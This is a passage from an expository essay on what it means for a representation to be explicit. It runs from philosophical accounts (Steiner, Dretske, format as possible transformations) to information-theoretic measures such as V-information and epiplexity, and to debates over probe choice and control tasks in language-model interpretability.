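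The objection is sound against a constant-time cut-off but much weaker against the later, graded measure. On that measure, the sentence about the kettle is highly explicit for anyone who reads English, and the police sentence is much less so. Hadley was right that an ordinary sentence should count as explicit, but that doesn't show that every sentence should, and the police sentence is a good reason to think some shouldn't.

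Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, took a position between the structural and process views. Their three conditions for explicit information keep a structural requirement but make explicitness a matter of degree. They also complained that earlier accounts had lost touch with psychology, and supported their conditions with studies by Annette Karmiloff-Smith and by Shanks and St. John.

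A combined account of this kind has two clear attractions. Its structural requirement excludes the chess program's unwritten goal, which is in effect available at every move but is not an item anywhere in the program. Its continuous dimension lets us rank "5" as more explicit than the fifth root of 3125, and plain sentences as more explicit than the police sentence.

### Steiner's definition

Steiner's proposal is closer to the structural view. He thinks process theorists confuse facts about the user of a representation with facts about its *vehicle*, the physical state that carries the information. As a result, they cannot count information as explicit if only one part of the visual system can use it, even though it is physically present and in use. They also fail to separate what a person is thinking now from what the person could easily recall, such as an old telephone number. These objections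 count more against Clark than against Kirsh, who required a symbol as well as quick access to it.

According to Steiner, a system explicitly represents a content at a given time when it contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying that content. Such structures can share parts. Suppose that units A and B fire together for "cat", B and C for "dog", and A and C for "horse". Each unit helps carry two contents, but each content has its own set of units, so all three can be explicit. Steiner excludes only total overlap, in which exactly the same units carry two contents at once. Connection weights usually do not represent knowledge explicitly by this standard, because the same weights store many pieces of it.

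The exclusion looks too strict for the states of a network. Take a layer of two units that encodes two quantities, a and b, as

h₁ = a + b  h₂ = a − b

Both units carry both quantities, so the overlap is total. But half the sum of the units gives a, and half their difference gives b, so a reader needs almost no computation to extract either one. Steiner could reply that the sum and the difference are distinct structures. That reply would handle the example, but it would make what counts as a structure depend on what a reader can easily compute.

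Steiner's definition can be applied to the numerals only once someone has decided what each expression has the function of carrying. If the function of "the fifth root of 3125" is to carry the number five, the expression is as explicit as "5". If its function is to carry a description, only the description is explicit. Under this definition, the police sentence is fully explicit. That is right in so far as nothing is missing from the page, but it leaves out the difficulty that makes the sentence interesting. An encrypted message also counts as explicit, because it is a distinct structure with the function of carrying its content, even though nobody without the key can read it.

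Steiner's definition reasonably distinguishes a system that currently has a representation of something from one that is merely able to produce one. But it does not distinguish a layer that has untangled a property from a layer that holds the same property in scrambled form. To draw that distinction, an account has to mention the processing needed to extract the property.

### Format as a set of possible transformations

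Most accounts of format start from public representations such as sentences, pictures and maps, and classify brain states by which of these they resemble. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, define format without that comparison, as the set of constraints that fix which transformations a representational system's vehicles can undergo. *Inner constraints* limit the values a vehicle can take, and *outer constraints* are the limits that one vehicle's value places on the values of others.

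They illustrate this with action figures. Some figures have arms that stop at any angle, and others have arms that click between a few positions, which is a difference in inner constraints. On some figures, moving one leg also moves the other, which is an outer constraint. Two figures with the same joints and linkages can take the same poses, even if they are made of different plastics.

In the two-pixel layer from the start of the discussion, each pixel and each unit can be treated as a vehicle that takes the value 0 or 1, so the inner constraints are the same before and after the layer. The pixels can take any combination of values, but the units h₁ and h₂ can never both be 1, so the layer has added an outer constraint. As a result, the sum of the two units is always 0 or 1, and it gives the answer about the edge directly.

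Formats in this sense help explain why some tasks are easy for a system. Female baboons keep track of ranks between families and ranks within each family. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggested that they represent these ranks in something like a tree diagram. When one female rises, a single change to the tree alters all her relations, whereas a list of sentences ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z") would need many separate corrections. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo accept the tree as a useful first guess, to be replaced by a description of the actual constraints.

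They attempt such a description for place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. The inner constraints are the firing rates each cell can take, and the outer constraints are the probabilities with which one cell's firing limits the firing of others. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate each other, but they do not lie side by side in the brain. The cells' firing also has a random element, and maps have nothing like it. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo therefore think it misleading to call the format map-like. On their description, it could serve any task that involves points in a space of relations, and there is evidence that the brain also uses the system for "distances" between concepts.

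This makes format independent of the experimenter, though perhaps not of every reader. The constraints hold in the system whether or not anyone trains a probe on it or interprets it. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani stress in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* that later parts of a cognitive system respond to a representation mechanically and do not interpret it as a person interprets a map.

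But later parts of the system still help determine the format. The voltage in a digital chip varies continuously, yet the circuits that receive it respond only to whether it falls in the range for 0 or the range for 1, so Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo count only two possible values. Likewise, they group a place cell's firing rates together when downstream processes treat them the same. If an engineer attached an analogue meter to the chip, finer differences in voltage would matter, and the same physical state would have a different format for the meter. The account therefore still depends on a reader, though the reader is now a mechanism inside the system rather than an interpreter.

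A list of possible transformations does not determine what is explicit, because extracting a property may take a system one step or a long series of steps. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo say that a format well suited to a task will typically require fewer, simpler or less demanding computations than a poorly suited one. To judge explicitness from format, someone has to specify the information and the reader, then measure how much computation the reader needs to extract that information. This comes close to Kirsh's measure.

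### Useful, usable and used

Kirsh's measure concerns only whether information is in a usable format. Baker and colleagues separate this from carrying information, usefulness and actual use, which are easily confused with it.

Useful information can be in a form that not everyone can use. An encrypted file may contain the address a thief needs, but only someone with the key can read it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to such a file. The average person's brain contains a highly specialised decoder for its own retina, so one could say that the retina represents objects for its owner but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. They conclude that claims about usable format always depend on assumptions about the decoder.

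Information can also be usable without being useful for the task at hand. Experimenters have trained image classifiers only to name objects, a task for which the direction an object faces is a distraction. A linear decoder can still read that direction from the middle layers, but not from the input or the output. Because usefulness depends on the task, information can become useful without any change in the state that carries it. For example, the texture of a maze's walls becomes useful to a rat once it tries to climb out.

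A state may carry useful information in a usable format and still have no effect on behaviour. Suppose that one brain area holds the location of food in a form that any simple decoder could read, but no pathway leads from this area to those that control movement. The animal would search as though the information were not there. A decoding experiment on that area would still succeed, because decoding measures only what a reader could do with the state. To find out whether the system uses the information, an experimenter has to test whether the state has a causal effect.

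Use does not guarantee explicitness either. A network's connection weights affect everything it does without making any one piece of knowledge explicit, at least on Steiner's definition. A system can also use a state that carries full information and still go wrong. People who put on glasses that flip the image from left to right at first reach to the left for an object on their right. The flip is reversible, so their visual states carry as much information about the object's position as before. They reach the wrong way because the rest of the system still processes those states as if they were in the old format.

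### Explicit representation and conscious knowledge

Psychologists often use "explicit" differently, for knowledge that a person is conscious of and can put into words. Steiner distinguishes this from explicit representation, since a system can represent a content explicitly without the person knowing it explicitly. His examples include priming and, more tentatively, blindsight.

In a typical priming experiment, volunteers put a list of words into alphabetical order. Later the experimenter flashes strings of letters for about 50 milliseconds each and asks whether they are real words. The volunteers correctly identify words from the list more often than other words, although they never tried to remember the list and don't realise that the test involves it. People with blindsight have lost part of their visual field through damage to the visual cortex. They report seeing nothing there, but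 can often tell whether something is present.

Steiner thinks that the contents in such cases are probably explicit, partly because they have neural correlates. The behaviour alone shows only that the information is in the system and has effects. In blindsight, the information may be in an unusual format, or it may be in a usable format but fail to reach the processes behind awareness and speech. Only the first would be a failure of explicitness. Kirsh's measure could express this difference if it applies to parts of a creature as well as to the whole. A primed word might then be explicit for the process that recognises words but inaccessible to the process that answers questions about what the person remembers.

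Being able to describe something is also a poor test of conscious knowledge. Someone who hears a noise can often point straight at its source without being able to say where it is. As Kirsh argues, nobody would doubt that this person knows explicitly where the sound came from.

Some theorists have nevertheless tied explicit representation to consciousness. Martínez-Manrique (2004), in *Explicitness and nonconnectionist vehicle theories of consciousness*, criticises O'Brien and Opie for treating explicitness as structural and as both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. He argues that these assumptions force them to look for an intrinsic property of activity patterns that separates conscious states from unconscious ones. They proposed stability. Steiner's counterexample is the retina, whose light receptors can hold a stable pattern of activity that encodes something about the scene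 without anyone being aware of that pattern. Crick and Koch's weaker claim, that explicit representation is necessary but not sufficient for a conscious percept, is compatible with the retina example, priming and either explanation of blindsight.

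## Measuring information for a reader with limited powers

Kirsh ranked representations by how much computation a creature needs to extract information from them. Machine-learning researchers have since built a related idea into information theory. Mutual information measures how much an ideal predictor gains from seeing a state. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal predictor with one that must choose from a limited set of functions. Cryptographers had already taken a similar step by studying what an adversary with limited resources can learn, because a code may be safe in practice even though unlimited computing power would break it.

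### V-information

The definition starts from a *predictive family* V, the set of functions the reader may use. Each function takes a state h, or no input (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible value of a property Y. V could be all linear probes, for example, or all networks with one hidden layer. Xu and colleagues impose one condition, called optional ignorance. For any probabilities that a function in V can return, V must also contain a function that returns them for every input. This lets the reader ignore the state and make a fixed guess.

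The *V-entropy* is the average surprise that remains when the reader uses the best function in V:

H_V(Y | h) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[h](Y)

Here f[h](Y) is the probability that f gave to the true value of Y. Putting ∅ in place of h gives H_V(Y | ∅), the surprise of a reader who has no state to look at. *V-information* is the difference between the two:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h)

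The information a limited reader can get from the state about the property is never negative, because the reader can always ignore the state and make a fixed guess. It is zero if the two are independent.

If V contains every possible function, the best one returns the true probabilities. The V-entropies are then ordinary entropies, and V-information equals mutual information. If instead Y is a number and the reader predicts it with a bell curve of fixed width, centred on a linear function of the state, the surprise grows with the squared distance between the outcome and the centre. The best function is then the one that least-squares regression finds, and V-information is the amount of variance in Y that the regression explains, so experimenters who report variance explained are reporting a kind of V-information.

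V-information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. One popular estimator of mutual information can never return more than the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch. For V-information, Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error that is tighter for simpler families. For the linear bell-curve family, the limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

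### Why processing can add V-information

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference from mutual information with RSA, an encryption method in which anyone may know the key for encrypting but only the recipient holds the key for decrypting. Let X be an encrypted message, t(X) the decrypted text, and Y a label such as the topic. With unlimited computing power a reader could work out either text from the other, so both have the same mutual information with the topic. Now let V be a set of ordinary language-processing functions. These can predict the topic from the plain text but hardly at all from the encrypted one:

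I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

Decryption has raised the V-information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise mutual information. The proof of the inequality relied on a reader who has X being able to compute anything that a layer computes from X, which a limited reader may be unable to do. To predict the topic as well from the encrypted message, the reader would need a function that decrypts the message and then predicts the topic, and V may not contain one. If, for every predictor in V, V also contained a function that decrypts the message and then applies that predictor, decryption would add nothing for that reader.

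*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Xu and colleagues do not explicitly prove that the inequality can fail. The RSA example also assumes that RSA is hard to break, but a much smaller example works without that assumption.

### The exclusive-or of two bits

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, which is the same rule that defines the edge in the two-pixel pictures. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair bits and Y their exclusive-or. The mutual information between the pair (x₁, x₂) and Y is 1 bit, as it was for the pictures.

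Let V be the linear probes that compute z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and give the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to Y being 1. With every weight at zero, a probe answers ½ each time and has an average surprise of 1 bit. No other weights do better. The surprise is log₂(1 + e^z) when Y is 0 and log₂(1 + e^(−z)) when Y is 1. The curve log₂(1 + e^z) bends upwards everywhere, so it never drops below its tangent at zero:

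log₂(1 + e^z) ≥ 1 + cz, where c = 1/(2 ln 2)

Write z₀₀, z₁₀, z₀₁ and z₁₁ for the totals on the four equally likely pairs. Applying the tangent to each pair and averaging gives

average surprise ≥ 1 + (c/4)(z₀₀ + z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁)

The bracket is always zero, because z₀₀ + z₁₁ and z₁₀ + z₀₁ both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The surprise therefore never falls below 1 bit. A reader without the state also has a surprise of 1 bit, so the linear V-information is 0.

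If a layer keeps both bits and adds their product as a third number, the exclusive-or becomes a weighted sum of the three numbers, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. A linear probe can then compute z = k(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₁x₂ − 1) for any positive k.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −k |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | k |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | k |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −k |

The surprise is now log₂(1 + e^(−k)) on every pair, so the probe gains 0.55 bits with k = 1, 0.93 with k = 3, and 0.99 with k = 5. The gain approaches 1 bit as the weights grow, but doesn't reach it with any finite weights. The definition of V-entropy takes the limit, so the linear V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because the two bits already determined their product.

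The layer computed its state from the two input bits alone, yet a linear reader could get a full bit of information from that state that it could not get from the inputs. So the data-processing inequality fails for V-information. Linear regression likewise explains 0% of the variance before the layer and 100% after it.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that V-information also depends on direction. Two large primes and their product determine each other, but multiplying the primes is easy and factoring the product is very hard. Finzi and colleagues found a similar gap with a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates according to its own state and its two neighbours'. A transformer predicted the row after eight steps of an update rule called Rule 30 as well as theory allows, but it kept falling short when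 it had to predict the original row from the result.

### A reader that has to learn

V-information assumes that the reader has already found the best function in V. A real probe has to find it from examples. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell limit the reader by its evidence. The reader starts with a range of possible beliefs about how the state relates to the property, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities on a data set d. *Bayesian mutual information* is the amount by which seeing the state then reduces the reader's average surprise:

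I_θ(h → Y | d) = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | h, d)

The θ marks that the surprise comes from the reader's own beliefs, while the outcomes occur with their true frequencies.

Bayesian information can be negative. Suppose a witness to a coin toss answers at random, but a trusting listener gives probability ⅔ to whichever side the witness names. The listener's surprise is 0.58 bits when the witness is right and 1.58 bits when the witness is wrong, which averages 1.08 bits. If the listener ignored the witness, the surprise would be 1 bit. The witness's answer therefore has Bayesian information of −0.08 bits for this listener, although its mutual information with the coin is zero.

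Under suitable conditions, Bayesian information approaches one of the older measures as the reader gets more data. It approaches mutual information if the reader's possible beliefs include the truth. Otherwise it approaches V-information, where V is the set of those possible beliefs.

Pimentel and Cotterell tested readers on parts of speech and on grammatical relations between words. With very little data, the readers overfitted, so BERT's embeddings gave them less information than a simple fixed distribution over the labels. With the plentiful data available for English, the embeddings of ALBERT, a related model, gave them the most information.

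The measure is meant to capture ease of extraction, and it does separate states that V-information treats as equal. Two states may both allow a perfect linear probe, although one needs a hundred examples to train it and the other needs a million. However, the measure assumes a reader who is new to the state. The later layers of a trained network are already trained to read it, so they may easily use a property that a new probe would need many examples to learn.

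### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues make a related complaint. V-information restricts the functions a reader may use, but not the time it takes to find the best one. They instead consider all programs that run within a time limit T and predict Y from h, and choose the one with the smallest total of

length of the program in bits + surprise that remains about Y

Here h stands for all the states in a data set and Y for all the labels. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, and the remaining surprise is the *time-bounded entropy*. Roughly, epiplexity is the structure the reader can find in the time available, and time-bounded entropy is whatever still looks random. Finzi and colleagues mostly apply these definitions to data that isn't split into inputs and labels.

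Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can differ greatly, as they do for the output of a pseudorandom generator. The generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random one. A reader with unlimited computing power would find only as much entropy in the string as the seed contains. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a reader with a realistic time limit, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the string and the epiplexity is close to a small constant.

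They also trained language models on cellular automata, to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its random starting state. The starting row determines the result exactly, so the mutual information between the two always equals the result's Shannon entropy. Under Rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the models soon predicted the result almost perfectly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. Under Rule 30, the models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was negligible. Under Rule 54, the models improved slowly and steadily, which gave high epiplexity and moderate time-bounded entropy.

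Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to judge the value of training data, so applying it to explicitness is an extension. This extension suggests that a state makes a property explicit when a short program can read the property from the state with little remaining uncertainty. Low epiplexity alone is not enough, since under Rule 30 the best program is short only because it does little more than guess.

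The extension also shows that the phrase "little further computation" is ambiguous, since it could mean a short program or a short running time. In another experiment with Rule 54, models above a certain compute budget suddenly reached lower epiplexity, probably because they had enough compute to simulate the automaton step by step. Simulation takes a shorter program but more running time.

### What a state has discarded

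One can instead keep the unlimited reader and examine what else the state carries. The philosopher Fred Dretske treated information as objective. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he wrote that it exists in a signal "whether or not anyone appreciates this fact or knows how to extract it". On his account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain, given what the receiver already knows. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected to this demand for certainty.

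In *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) distinguished two ways for a signal to carry a fact. It carries the fact in *digital form* if it carries no more specific information about the same thing. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" is an example. A photograph of the cup carries the same fact in *analog form*, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like.

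For Dretske, recognising something means converting information about it into digital form, which involves discarding the rest of the information. A child with keen eyesight may receive more information from a daffodil than a short-sighted teacher does, but only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil. To recognise the flower, the child needs to code the same information differently.

Dretske's mechanical example is a speedometer connected to four tones that signal which gear a new driver should use. The needle can show any whole speed from 0 to 99 miles per hour, so a reading carries about 6.6 bits if all speeds are equally likely. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49, so it carries 2 bits and does not distinguish 32 from 43 miles per hour.

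Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer graded measures in a similar spirit. For a feature Y, a neural response h and other features n, they define

sensitivity = I(Y; h) / H(Y)

specificity = I(Y; h) / H(h)

invariance = 1 − I(n; h | Y) / H(h | Y)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the response's variation that carries information about the feature. Invariance is 1 if the other features make no difference to the response once the feature is fixed. In Dretske's example, the needle and the tones are both perfectly sensitive to the correct gear. The tones have a specificity of 1, but the needle's is only 0.26 because most of its movement makes no difference to which gear is correct.

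The data-processing inequality implies that sensitivity can only stay level or fall from one stage of processing to the next, but Pohl and colleagues report that specificity and invariance to complex features tend to rise. Researchers can use sophisticated models to decode an object's category from early visual areas, but neural populations in the inferotemporal cortex respond in a way that is highly specific to category and changes little with the object's orientation.

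### A layer that discards nothing

Specificity, sensitivity and invariance stay the same across a lossless layer, even if the layer makes a property easier to read. In the exclusive-or example, adding the product made the exclusive-or readable by a linear probe, but each pair of bits still had its own state. The entropy of the state was 2 bits before and after, so its specificity to the exclusive-or was ½ both times. Sensitivity and invariance didn't change either, and the same holds for any other feature, because giving each state its own new label changes none of the entropies in the formulas.

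Dretske considered a similar case, a buzzer that sounds only when a scene matches a photograph in every detail the photograph shows. The buzz carries exactly the same information as the photograph. Dretske accepted that this information "has merely been physically transformed" and that nothing has recognised anything. By that standard, no layer of an injective language model, taken as a whole, recognises anything about its prompt. This view of recognition is consistent, but it gives no way to compare one layer with another.

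Discarding information is not sufficient for explicitness either. If the encrypted message carries only its plain text, it carries that text in digital form, with a specificity of 1. It therefore counts as explicit by this test, as it did on Steiner's definition.

A defender of the approach could measure parts of the state separately, but this credits a layer with a change only if the defender limits which parts count. Suppose a layer keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with the exclusive-or of the two. The layer loses no information, but its second unit alone now has a specificity of 1, while neither original bit alone carries any information about the exclusive-or. Pohl and colleagues allow for this comparison, since researchers can apply their measures to whichever aspect of a response matters. But the exclusive-or is also an aspect of the raw bits, since some function computes it from them, and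 its specificity is 1 there as well. The defender therefore has to allow only certain aspects, such as single units or weighted sums, which amounts to limiting the functions a reader may use, as V does.

A measurement can also assume a limited reader. Entropy has no simple counterpart for continuous responses, so neuroscientists often sort the responses into bins before calculating specificity. This treats the reader as unable to distinguish responses within the same bin. A lossless layer can then raise the measured specificity by moving similar cases into the same bin.

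Specificity is still useful alongside V-information. A state can make one property available to a linear reader while carrying many others equally well, and V-information for the first property does not measure this.

### The choice of V

V-information makes explicitness relative to V, and its definition leaves the choice of V open. For the exclusive-or, the choice changes the answer completely:

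| What the reader may do | Information from the two bits | With the product added |
|---|---|---|
| Make a fixed guess | 0 | 0 |
| Turn a weighted sum into a probability, as above | 0 | 1 bit |
| Draw a flat boundary and give one probability on each side | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Use a network with a hidden layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Use any function | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The second and third families could both be called linear, and each can classify three of the four pairs correctly. A reader in the third family can separate (0, 0) from the other pairs, answer "no" for it with certainty, and give "yes" a probability of ⅔ for the other three. A reader in the second family cannot assign these probabilities, because its confidence must grow with distance from the boundary, so it would be most confident about the one pair it gets wrong.

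The formalism does not require V to be simple. The only condition on V is optional ignorance, so V could contain only fixed guesses and the exclusive-or function, and that reader would then get the full bit from the raw bits. Xu and colleagues regard the need to state V openly as "a feature instead of a bug".

A yes-or-no verdict on decodability also needs a threshold. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* treats decodability as a joint property of the state, the family of readouts and a tolerance for error.

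The 0.31 bits in the table could count as success or failure under the definition in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), depending on the tolerance.

A study's purpose can narrow the choice of decoder. Pohl and colleagues note that a flexible decoder is better for estimating how much information a response carries, while a decoder that models how the brain reads the response should have only the brain's abilities. Those abilities are uncertain. Baker and colleagues observe that the family of linear decoders may be too narrow, because single neurons can perform nonlinear computations, or too broad, because each neuron connects to relatively few others and cannot take a weighted sum of a whole population.

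## How the choice of probe changes the verdict

V-information makes the choice of probe a stated assumption, and for the exclusive-or of two bits, that assumption determined the verdict. The effect of this choice is harder to see in real networks, where a linear probe and a much larger one often score almost the same but can support different conclusions about what the network has done. Language model researchers have debated this since 2019.

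### Control tasks and selectivity

The argument began when Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high score shows that a network's states encode grammar, or only that the probe has learned grammar from its training examples. They studied ELMo, a language model with one layer of word embeddings that ignore context and two higher layers that use the rest of the sentence. Their probes labeled each word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences, with one of 45 parts of speech.

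For comparison, they built a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and using it wherever that word occurred, so "cat" might always count as an adverb and "quickly" as a noun. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so testing on new sentences does not expose the memorising. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

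| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo has sorted words by part of speech. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, did not help; selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on what it can learn as well as on the representation.

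Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the order of ELMo's two higher layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the word embeddings, and knowing the word is usually enough to determine its part of speech. An untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word embeddings supports this explanation. The linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on it, nearly as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

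On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the more selective probe was less accurate. A bilinear probe, which combines two states through a single table of weights, got 89.0% right with a selectivity of 6.6, while a probe with a hidden layer got 92.3% right with a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and that an experimenter might then reasonably choose the probe with a hidden layer.

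### What a control task measures

Selectivity measures how much a probe could memorise, but not whether it relied on memorising in the real task. A large probe may well be using grammatical structure in ELMo's states even if it could have done the task by memorising. Low selectivity therefore weakens the evidence for that structure but is not evidence against it.

Control tasks catch false positives. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used probes with a hidden layer to test whether the colour of an object could be read from the states of six language models. In every model, the right answer was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82% of the time. But a control probe did as well or better on all six, so these scores do not show that the states encode colour. Other properties passed easily. For hypernyms (the category a word falls under, as "dog" falls under "animal"), the real probe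 scored at least 0.93 on two models and the control at most 0.20.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that something other than the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, contrary to the reasoning behind control tasks. They compared two ordinary probes of GPT-2 with a method that has no separate classifier. This method trains a *prefix*, a series of artificial embeddings placed before the text, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. They also tried all three methods on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

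| Method | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity | Real labels, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

The prefix is the worst of the three methods by selectivity but the best by the other common test, which is that a good probe should do badly on an untrained network. When Li and colleagues switched to the untrained network, accuracy on random labels also fell for every method, from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prefix. So the control score depends on the state as well as the probe. This makes sense, because a probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the word's label, and some states make words easier to recognise than others.

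Selectivity also depends on how the experimenter builds the control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, because random labels tied to words were easier to decode than the true values. For statistics of short word sequences, the test set contained only sequences absent from the training set, so memorising did not help. The control probe scored below zero, and selectivity therefore exceeded the real probe's score. In such cases, changes in selectivity may still be meaningful, but its absolute size means little.

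Two controls can also test different things about the same probe. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a successful answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could score from position alone. The other shuffled the real labels within each position, to test whether the probe could separate successful states from unsuccessful ones at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

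### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues thought the preference for simple probes was a mistake. If the goal is to measure mutual information, as they proposed, a weak probe is just a poor instrument. On average, a probe's surprise equals the true conditional entropy plus an error D, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative:

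surprise of the probe = H(Y | h) + D

Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

estimated information = I(Y; h) − D

Apart from sampling error, every probe underestimates the information, and the most predictive probe underestimates it least. On this view, there is "no difference" between learning the task and finding the structure, because both depend only on how well the state determines the label.

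They also criticised control tasks directly. A word in a control task always has the same label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, so a simple lookup table is the ideal control probe. They asked why a method should penalise memorisation when speakers of a language have to memorise so much. This objection seems weak, because selectivity penalises memorisation by the probe, not by the language model.

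Hewitt and Liang found that the larger probe often mislabeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe did so much less often. They suspected that the larger probe's hidden layer was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, creating a distinction that is absent from ELMo itself. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger probe is more accurate overall, so researchers who rely on it are less likely to misread what the state contains.

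### Negative gains in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues then applied their approach to a multilingual version of BERT. They measured how much more information its embeddings contain about parts of speech than fastText's vectors, which are the same for a given word in every sentence. They assumed that BERT's embeddings are unique, so that an embedding determines the word, and the word determines the fastText vector. By the data-processing inequality, BERT's embeddings therefore can't contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying size and kept the one that did best on validation data.

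| Language | Training words | Surprise left with BERT | Surprise left with fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.27 bits |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages and negative in the other six, though the Telugu loss rounds to zero.

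The inequality is safe, because it concerns the true quantities and the table shows estimates. Each estimate contains a probe's error, so

estimated gain = true gain − D(BERT) + D(fastText)

The result is negative whenever the probe on BERT falls short by enough. In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of surprise, so the true uncertainty given fastText is at most 0.23 bits, and given BERT it can be no higher. The BERT probe left 0.36 bits, so, leaving aside sampling error, it missed at least 0.13 bits of available information. A function that identifies the word from BERT's embedding exists, but the probe had to learn it from a limited number of examples. Training set size can't be the whole explanation, since Marathi had the fewest words and a clear gain.

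Pimentel and colleagues took the negative gains as one more reason to define ease of extraction. The gains also weaken the case for using the best probe, because even the best of 50 networks extracted only part of the available information. The experiment measured how much these networks could learn to extract from these data sets.

Hewitt and colleagues, who had answered that mutual information was never the goal of probing, treat the probe family as a hypothesis about format. Researchers who choose linear probes are proposing that a weighted sum relates the state to the property, while those who choose a larger family are proposing a looser relation. When probes from different families give different results for the same state, they are testing different hypotheses, so both results can be correct. This removes the contradiction but leaves open which hypothesis has to hold for a representation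 to count as explicit. Several proposals try to make the choice of family less arbitrary.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count a probe's complexity against it. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, using a probe to predict them. The receiver needs the probe too, so the *description length* is the number of bits needed to describe the probe plus the number needed to encode the labels using its predictions. Finzi and colleagues minimise a similar total over programs.

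One version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights and uses more bits for weights that need greater precision. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender then uses that probe to encode the labels up to 0.2% of the data, both sides retrain, and the process continues in growing blocks until the receiver has all the labels. If a probe can learn the property from a few examples, the later blocks take few bits.

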